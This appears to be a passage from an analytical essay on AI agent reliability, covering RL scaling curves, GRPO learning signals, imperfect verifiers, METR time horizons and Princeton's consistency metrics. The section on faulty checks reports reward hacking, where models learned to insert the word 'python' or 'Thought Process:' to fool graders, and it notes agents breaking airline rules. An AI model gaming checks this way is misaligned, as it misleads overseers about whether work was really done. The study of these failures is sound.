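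Transfer between tasks could shorten this considerably, but the results so far are mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics always improved performance in mathematics. On many other tasks, it helped one of their two models and harmed the other, even though both had trained on the same problems. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with smooth gains on tasks that weren't in the training. But it is a company's account of its own product, and it omits the figures that would show how different those tasks were from the training tasks.

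### Ceilings

The largest published study of RL scaling for language models used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of unseen problems that a model solved after an amount *C* of computing:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_\text{mid}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, $C_\text{mid}$ is the point at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the results of the next 50,000 well. The best recipe had a ceiling of 61% on difficult mathematics problems.

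Far along the curve, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as $C^{-B}$, where $C$ is compute. In one comparison $B$ was about 2, so tripling compute cuts the remaining distance roughly tenfold. A run like this gets close to its ceiling quickly, but the failures above the ceiling remain as a persistent tail for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems.

Developers don't keep the model and the recipe fixed, though. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, and a larger model overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Each change starts a new curve, much as neural networks did for speech recognition. The study's estimates are also too imprecise to distinguish a ceiling of 98% from one of 99.9%, because repeated runs gave ceilings that differed by about two points either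 way. That difference hardly matters for a model that solves 61% of its problems, but it is critical for an agent approaching 99.9% reliability. Khatri and colleagues left agents to future work.

Several companies describe log-linear growth instead of an S-curve, meaning that the pass rate rises by the same number of points each time computing increases tenfold. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". Meta describes log-linear growth on the Muse Spark training tasks in both pass@1 (success on a single attempt) and pass@16 (at least one success in 16 attempts). Growth in both suggests that the model became more reliable without narrowing its range, at least over 16 attempts.

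A straight line and an S-curve are hard to tell apart until a run approaches its ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the first 200 cycles of two runs, then continued training to cycle 350. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included code flattened out, as expected from the S-curve. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the straight line must eventually bend, and only the part after the bend would show how failures disappear above 99%.

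The choice of measure also affects how smooth progress looks. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents that weren't language models, and couldn't reliably extrapolate the agents' average scores. But the agents' Elo ratings, which rank them against one another as in chess, rose steadily with compute. The researchers still argue against expecting such a scaling law in every environment, because one of their two games had an irregular stretch within its smooth overall trend.

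### What the gains cost

The best-known argument that RL will get too expensive is the philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times more RL training raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, so he estimated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL training. He estimated that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more.

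He argued that early gains had been cheap because companies started with so little RL. Increasing RL tenfold, from 1% to 10% of the cost of the original training, adds little to the total cost. Once RL costs as much as the original training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He thought the leading companies were near that point and expected perhaps one more cheap jump.

His estimate can also be applied to reliability. If the score follows an S-curve in the logarithm of computing that levels off at 100%, a climb from 20% to 80% over a 10,000-fold increase corresponds to a *B* of 0.3. Each additional nine of reliability would take about 2,000 times as much computing as the last. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of RL for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro model at $2.6 million, and 2,000 times that is $5.2 billion. A company might pay this once, for one more nine across all its agents,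 but it could not pay 2,000 times as much again for the next one.

This arithmetic probably overstates the cost, because it assumes the training method never improves. Ord had to read his slopes off charts from which OpenAI had removed the computing figures, and they concern a mathematics competition, where the remaining problems are also the hardest. Khatri and colleagues got higher scores from the same computing by changing the training recipe, and He and colleagues got up to 1.7 times the efficiency by dividing the data better. Karpathy also reported that coding agents improved sharply within weeks of Ord's essay. That is consistent with Ord's view, since he expected one more jump from RL and further gains from longer thinking. Ord does seem right that companies can't repeat the early increases at the original cost.

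### When almost every attempt succeeds

GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If all 16 attempts succeed, each equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all 16 fail. For a group of *G* attempts with *k* successes, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the strength of the update as

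$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

which is largest when half the attempts succeed. A single failure among 16 still gives about half the maximum, so one rare failure can teach the agent a good deal. The difficulty is getting one to occur. If each attempt fails with probability *F*, the share of groups with mixed scores is $1 - F^{16} - (1-F)^{16}$.

| Failure rate | Groups of 16 with mixed scores |
|---|---|
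| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, more than 98 groups in 100 contribute nothing to training. Below 1%, each tenfold drop in the failure rate cuts the share of useful groups about tenfold. Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts needed. A failure this rare appears once in 1,000 attempts on average, however the developer groups them, and the same rule applies in software testing.

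Groups without a signal are common long before that. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found identical scores in 59% of the training steps of a run on mathematics problems with groups of eight. The share rose from 54% early in the run to 62% late. Some of these groups were all wrong rather than all right, and those may do more harm. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated at −0.86 with the model's relative performance.

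Developers often respond by dropping easy tasks. In Khatri and colleagues' recipe, a problem that the model has solved at least 90% of the time never comes up again, and this raised the ceiling on performance. Dropping these problems suits developers who want the highest average score, because the computing goes to problems the model still gets wrong. But training on each problem stops once the model reaches 90% reliability, so any further improvement on it has to come from what the model learns on other problems.

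### Looking for the failures

The table assumes that every refund has the same small chance of failure. Failures in real work tend to cluster, which improves the outlook. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that the agent gets 998 refunds in 1,000 right every time and fails half the time on the other two. Those two would give mixed scores in practically every group. Once the developer has found them, it can train on them, or on variations of them, as often as needed.

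Targeted training of this kind has had some success with tasks that a model nearly always fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first uses repeated attempts to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model can solve. A stronger teacher then helps the model reach a first success, which RL alone might never have found, and RL makes the new behaviour reliable. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from three families.

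Finding unknown failures in an agent that nearly always succeeds is harder. One proposal is to train a second model to invent difficult cases and reward it when the agent fails at a task that has a valid solution. Such an adversary could make a one-in-a-thousand failure occur in half the attempts. Some evidence suggests that invented environments are good enough for this. In He and colleagues' tests, performance began to collapse at about nine synthetic environments for every real one, compared with about three synthetic tasks for every real task. But those tests measured average success, so they don't show that invented cases would match the ones customers bring.

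### When the check is wrong

An automatic check can fail a correct attempt or pass a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong attempts that the check passes and $\rho^-$ the share of correct attempts that it fails. If the errors are random, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

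$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

but still points the right way as long as *J* is positive. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of the questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, against 76% with correct scores.

The model's starting ability can make a bad check look better than it is. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model's best average score was 0.892 when the check made 5% errors in each direction and 0.781 when it made 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. Most of the 0.892 therefore did not depend on the check, and the tolerance for moderate errors applies only to the remaining 0.11 or so.

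Errors in a check are much more dangerous when an agent can trigger them deliberately, because RL reinforces whatever triggers them. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the check passed any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its true success rate fell from 86% to 0.6%. A refund check that covers only the final state of the database has a similar but less obvious flaw. It would pass an agent that saved a step by not verifying the customer's identity.

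Even random errors in the check become a serious problem when the agent is highly reliable, and researchers have mostly tested them on less reliable agents. Suppose the agent fails on one refund in 1,000 and the check wrongly fails 1% of correct refunds. In 1,000 attempts, the check will flag about 11 failures, ten of them false. The average update still points in the right direction, but distinguishing the real failure from the false ones takes far more attempts. To cut the agent's failure rate by another factor of ten, the developer first has to make the check more accurate than the agent.

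### Work that no program can check

Much office work has no single correct final state. A program can check that a shop paid the right amount, but it can't easily check whether the agent explained a refusal fairly. Tasks that programs can't easily check get less training, because people have to judge each attempt and are too slow to judge millions.

A rubric offers a partial solution. It breaks a good answer into weighted criteria, such as giving the reason for a refusal, quoting the correct rule and mentioning the right to appeal, and another model scores each one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary automatic check is a rubric with a single criterion, so the rest of the training cycle can stay the same. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports a study in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions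 worked better than using either alone.

Model graders make it possible to use RL on far more kinds of work than automatic checks alone would allow, and they are affordable. For MiMo-V2.6-Pro, graders took 12.7% of the RL budget, or about $330,000, compared with 43.8% for generating attempts and 43.5% for updating the model. The graders were used partly to tell good solutions from poor ones that had passed the same tests.

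The weak point of this training is the accuracy of its automatic checks. Checks based on fixed rules tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected format, while model graders tend to accept wrong ones, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also observes. On one mathematics test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based check rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model grader accepted 34% of the wrong ones. Some graders approve an answer consisting of a single colon. In one training run, 94% of the model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its grader rewarded.

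Developers can block tricks like these once they notice them, but graders that miss more as the agent improves are a harder problem. In another study in the same review, a grader without a reference answer caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The grader has to improve at least as fast as the agent. Otherwise, a growing share of the agent's remaining mistakes are convincing enough to pass, and training rewards them along with the correct answers.

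## How success falls with task length, and how fast that is changing

If training removes failures as quickly as its advocates expect, agents should complete increasingly long tasks at the same success rate. METR's time horizon measures the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. People usually quote the 50% horizon, but a shop that wants to stop checking an agent's refunds needs a success rate of 99% or more. Estimating the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon requires an assumption about how success falls as tasks get longer.

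### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. For most of its tasks, METR hires skilled people and times how long they take. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, METR counts it as a two-hour task.

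An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and programs score the results (people review suspicious runs for cheating). Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to success against the logarithm of task length. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta$ = 0.6, each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8.

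A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

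### From 50% to 99%

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate *q*:

$$h_q = h \cdot 2^{-\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}.$$

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, and its log-odds of success rise by 0.6 each time task length halves, which is about the slope METR's mid-2025 results imply, then its 80% horizon is 3 hours 14 minutes. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, which makes the horizon about five times shorter. For 99% success, the log-odds are 4.6, which gives 7.7 halvings and a horizon about 200 times shorter, or about five minutes.

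Ord proposed a simpler model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of going fatally wrong in every minute of a task. METR's driving estimate treats disengagements the same way. With the 50% horizon *h* as the half-life, the success rate is

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad h_q = h\,\log_2(1/q),$$

and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is about 3 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 69 times shorter. The table applies both models to the 16-hour agent, and adds a logistic curve with a flatter slope.

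| Model | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (half-life) | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 3 hours 14 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Logistic, slope 0.4 | 1 hour 27 minutes | 21 minutes | 20 seconds |

The three curves agree exactly at 50% but differ by a factor of about 40 at 99%. The entries in the last column are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

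### Does an agent have a half-life?

The half-life model implies that every agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon. In METR's published figures, the ratio for four leading models of 2025 ranged from 4.3 to 10.7, so their success falls more gradually with task length than a constant hazard implies. Compared with a half-life curve through the same 50% point, these agents do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, which matter more to anyone who wants high reliability.

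Repeated attempts at the same task are also evidence against the simple version. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The chance of failure evidently varies a lot between tasks, as it did for GPT-4o in *τ-bench*, and length explains little of the variation among these tasks.

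That could explain the gradual decline. If some kinds of task are risky and others safe, the risky ones account for most failures at short lengths, while the safe ones keep the average success rate up at long lengths. Brady and colleagues showed that a mixture of software faults slows the decline in the same way. Ord's model could therefore still hold within each kind of task.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a task's difficulty for AI does not rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, a more awkward problem that also affects METR's curve. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. When he let the data bend the line, it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight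 elsewhere. The bent line also predicted results it hadn't been fitted to better than the straight line did.

Under a constant hazard, an agent that fails 2% of two-minute tasks should fail 26% of half-hour tasks. In Fithian's data, tasks of these two lengths are about equally hard. This also makes the 99% horizons in the table much less meaningful, since 5 minutes and 14 minutes both lie in the range where difficulty barely changes with length. A small change in an agent's performance could move its 99% horizon from two minutes to thirty, or back.

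### The series so far

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated results for 14 models. The table shows some of those results as they stood before METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. The last row comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
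| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Horizons doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onward, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. These figures depend partly on the choice of tasks, since the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days on the old task suite and 131 on the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made progress look faster even though the models were the same.

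The suite had too few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as writing that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Fithian finds that going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models took 21 months to cover the easier stretch, from GPT-4 to o1, which was released in December 2024 and has a 40-minute horizon by Lee's figures. They then covered most of the harder stretch in 11 months. If the flat region in Fithian's curve is real, the chart understates how much progress sped up in 2025.

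*metr time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing. This reasoning is close to Ord's argument about the cost of further training.

### What a tail would look like on this chart

In the formula for $h_q$, the ratio between any two horizons depends only on the slope. If the slope stays the same, the 50%, 80% and 99% horizons all double at the same speed. The 99% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, but if progress is steady, it reaches any given length after a fixed delay. With a slope of 0.6, that delay is 7.7 doublings, or just under two years at 89 days per doubling.

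The same formula gives the time each nine takes on a task of fixed length. Once failures are rare, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the failure rate by $e^{-\beta}$, so a nine takes

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\beta}$$

doublings. That is 3.8 doublings at a slope of 0.6, or about 11 months at 89 days each. It is roughly twice as fast as Karpathy's recollection of Tesla, and far faster than METR's driving estimate.

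A persistent tail would appear as a flattening in the slope of success against task length. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon grows from one hour to 16 hours while its slope flattens from 0.6 to 0.4. Its 99% horizon would then grow only from 18 seconds to 20. A chart of 50% horizons would show four doublings, but a customer who needs 99% reliability would see almost no improvement.

METR considers the trends at 50% and 80% very similar, so it expects similar trends at higher success rates. In *Against the METR graph*, a hostile critique, Witkin agrees that the rates of improvement are similar. But several results from 2025 suggest flattening. The table combines METR's 50% horizons on the old suite with 80% horizons from *tdko's Shortform* (2025) and, for Claude Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The slopes are calculated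 from the ratios between the 50% and 80% horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.3 | 0.66 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.7 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 | 0.41 |

Between the first row and the last, the 50% horizon more than tripled, while the 80% horizon rose by about a third. The extrapolated 99% horizon would have fallen from 41 seconds to 7.

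These figures don't show that agents got worse at simple jobs. The interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the old suite ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours, and METR thought the upper end was probably noise. If the true horizon was near 110 minutes, the slope was 0.68 and had not flattened. The change from Opus 4 to GPT-5 is small enough to be chance. Four models from a single year also can't outweigh a series that goes back to 2019. But they are the most recent four with both figures here, and a flattening that had only just begun would look like this.

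The 80% figures do count against the most aggressive forecasts. A commenter replying to tdo pointed out that one curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 27 minutes. The curve was off by about three doublings, or nine months at 89 days per doubling. Progress slower than forecast is still compatible with reliability gaps closing smoothly.

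### How far to trust the human times

Every horizon depends on how long people took to do the tasks, and those times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

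The doubling time holds up because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor doesn't change it. If METR's contractors took twice as long as a proper expert on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time between doublings would be the same. Only an error that changes with task length would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, though he couldn't test whether it had. Those people would have finished sooner than ordinary experts, so the long tasks would take an ordinary expert longer than recorded, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

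Witkin also criticizes METR's sample of people, calling it small, biased and drawn from METR's own peers. That is a fair criticism of any claim that a model can do "12 hours of human work", but it matters less for the trend, for the reason just given.

His criticism of the tasks is more serious, and much of it appears in METR's original paper, which lists ways its tasks differ from real ones. Programs can score all of METR's tasks, which leaves less room for judgment. None involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

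A coding agent can run a test, see that it fails and try again, but an agent that refunds the wrong customer or emails a customer's details to a stranger gets no second attempt. Success on this kind of work should behave more like Ord's model, in which any single error fails the whole task. If so, a horizon measured on tasks that allow retries will overstate what the agent can do here.

METR says its horizons are based on how long tasks take someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee would finish the same task sooner, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than a day of that employee's work. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

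### The update of November 2026

METR tried to deal with some of these problems in a new suite. It published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

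The reported doubling time is 3.6 months (about 110 days), with weaker results on costlier tasks. This falls between METR's January figures for the periods since 2024 and since 2023, and means tenfold growth a year. The slowdown some people predicted for 2026 or 2027 is therefore not visible yet. At this pace, if the slope is still about 0.6, adding a nine of reliability on a task of fixed length takes about 14 months. If the slope has flattened to 0.4 and stays there, a nine takes about 21 months. The gap would close smoothly in either case, because a constant slope gives a constant time per nine. Each nine would take longer than the last only if the slope kept flattening.

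The new suite also includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America writes that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, while other reports describe some as borderline useful. These accounts may differ only in what they count as useful, and a researcher would still have to fix a borderline design. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

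We would expect these results if reinforcement learning works mainly where a program can check the answer. They do not yet show a persistent tail, because a skill can be far behind and still improve at the same rate as the others. METR's earlier comparison of different fields found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a field whose horizon is 100 times shorter is two years behind. A field whose horizon doubles only once a year would fall further behind every month. We can't tell from one round of judgment tasks whether the lag is constant or growing.

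Measurements inside companies suggest a large gap between tidy and messy work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do at work.

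## Whether agents give the same result on every run

METR calculates time horizons from average success rates, which don't show which tasks an agent can safely do unchecked. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of a shop's 1,000 daily refunds. Agent A gets every ordinary return right and every exchange wrong, so the shop can send exchanges to a clerk and let the agent handle everything else unchecked. Agent B has an 80% chance of getting any refund right, whatever its type, so somebody has to check all 1,000 to find the 200 that go wrong.

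Agent B is the better choice where a program can check the result. Its failures are random, so it would complete 99% of the tasks within three attempts, while Agent A would stay at 80% however often it tried.

### Twelve measures

Narayanan and his colleagues at Princeton, led by Stephan Rabanser, developed twelve metrics that distinguish agents like these. The metrics, each running from 0 to 1, cover the four parts of reliability, which the team took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

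| Part | What the metrics capture |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
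| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

The metric that separates Agent A from Agent B is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at a task, the task scores

$$1 - 4p(1-p),$$

and outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four agree, and 0.04 if only three do. Take five tasks. An agent that always solves four of them and never solves the fifth has 80% accuracy and a consistency of 1. An agent that solves each task in four runs out of five also has 80% accuracy, but its consistency is 0.36.

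The first version of the paper used an incorrect formula that gave zero to any task with even one run that differed from the rest, so the second agent would have scored 0. Four readers noticed the error, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's live dashboard. After the correction, the 15 agents' scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over two benchmarks. The new formula gives slightly high scores when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs instead of zero.

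The faulty scores are still useful because each one equals the share of tasks on which every run agreed. In an older copy of Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the most consistent of 13 agents scored 77% and the least consistent scored 31%. The most consistent agent had an accuracy of 83%. If it had had an 83% chance of success on every task, its five runs would have agreed on only about 40% of tasks. Its failures therefore depended heavily on the task, as GPT-4o's did in 2024, which makes it more like Agent A than Agent B.

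### The tests

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, files or code, and each has one short correct answer. The second is a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which remained after the researchers excluded 24 with known errors.

The researchers planned to run every task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. They also had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In further runs, they changed date formats and field names, or made tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules.

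The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but their published pseudocode implies that only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent. The software around the agent retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive tries, so all three retries fail about one time in ten. Most models scored close to 1 on this test, which is weak evidence that they would cope with a badly broken booking system.

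### What improved and what didn't

The next table compares the oldest model in the study with one of the newest. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark*. Haiku was a small, cheap model and GPT-5.5 a flagship, so the comparison somewhat overstates progress.

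| Measure | τ-bench: Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | τ-bench: GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GAIA: Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
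| Tasks with no rule broken | 36% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| Overall reliability (excludes safety) | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Calibration, scored as 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, improved most clearly. On τ-bench, the gap shrank from 67 percentage points to 11.

Rule-keeping improved about as much. Haiku broke a rule in 64% of the airline tasks and GPT-5.5 in 6%, roughly a tenfold drop, or one nine, in about two years. The remaining breaches were only slightly milder, with average severity falling from 0.70 to 0.60 on a scale where a moderate breach counts as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breaches across all the models. Some of the improvement may be due to the judge, because GPT-4o is much weaker than the newest agents and graders tend to miss more of a strong model's mistakes.

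Sensitivity to wording still varies a lot between models. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 kept 91% of its accuracy when the questions were reworded, which means a drop from about 63% to 57%. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the airline's small set of tools leaves less room for a misreading to do harm, whereas on the open web an agent may set off on an entirely different search. Not every rewording is faithful, however. In one of the paper's examples, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total", and an agent that books differently after reading that may be right to do so. (The example comes from a stronger level of rewording than the one behind the main results.)

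Discrimination matters most for a returns desk that wants to pass difficult cases to a clerk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every refund and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings don't help the desk pick out the refunds it got wrong. Newer models discriminated somewhat better on τ-bench, but for most of the 15 models, confidence was still almost no help in deciding which results to trust. Discrimination didn't clearly improve on GAIA, and some recent models got worse.

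Even GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 would help only modestly. If its confidence ratings for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, sending the least confident fifth of cases to a clerk would catch about 40% of the failures. The failure rate among the other cases would fall only from about 20% to 15%. The researchers also asked for the rating after the agent had finished, which is too late to stop a refund. Waymo's cars also need to recognize when they might fail, so that they can stop and ask for remote help.

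### Consistency, task by task

The consistency scores on τ-bench are easier to interpret as numbers of tasks. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, which is three runs through 26 tasks. Five complete runs couldn't produce that percentage, so the current τ-bench figures probably come from three runs per task, although the paper describes five. Assuming three runs, accuracy and consistency together imply the numbers below. The middle row uses Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

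| Model | Solved every time | Mixed results | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |

The number of tasks an airline might hand over to an agent rose from at most three to 18 or 19, which is far more progress than one would infer from the rise in consistency from 0.76 to 0.83. But the number of tasks with mixed results across runs barely fell. Those tasks produced at most 14 of Haiku's 62 failures and between 7 and 10 of GPT-5.5's 16. As fewer tasks are beyond an agent's ability, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining failures.

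With so few tasks, a drop from seven to five could be due to chance. Three successes in a row are also weak evidence that a task is safe to hand over, because an agent that fails 10% of the time will still succeed on all three runs 73% of the time.

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was less consistent than Haiku, but much of Haiku's consistency score of 0.84 came from failing the same questions every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored 0.84 while answering 79% of questions correctly. An agent that improves from very low accuracy passes through a middle range where mixed results are more likely, so its consistency can fall even as it gets better. This probably explains part of the paper's finding that small models are often as consistent as large ones. Narayanan and colleagues attribute this finding to large models having more ways to solve a problem.

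### How much the overall score can bear

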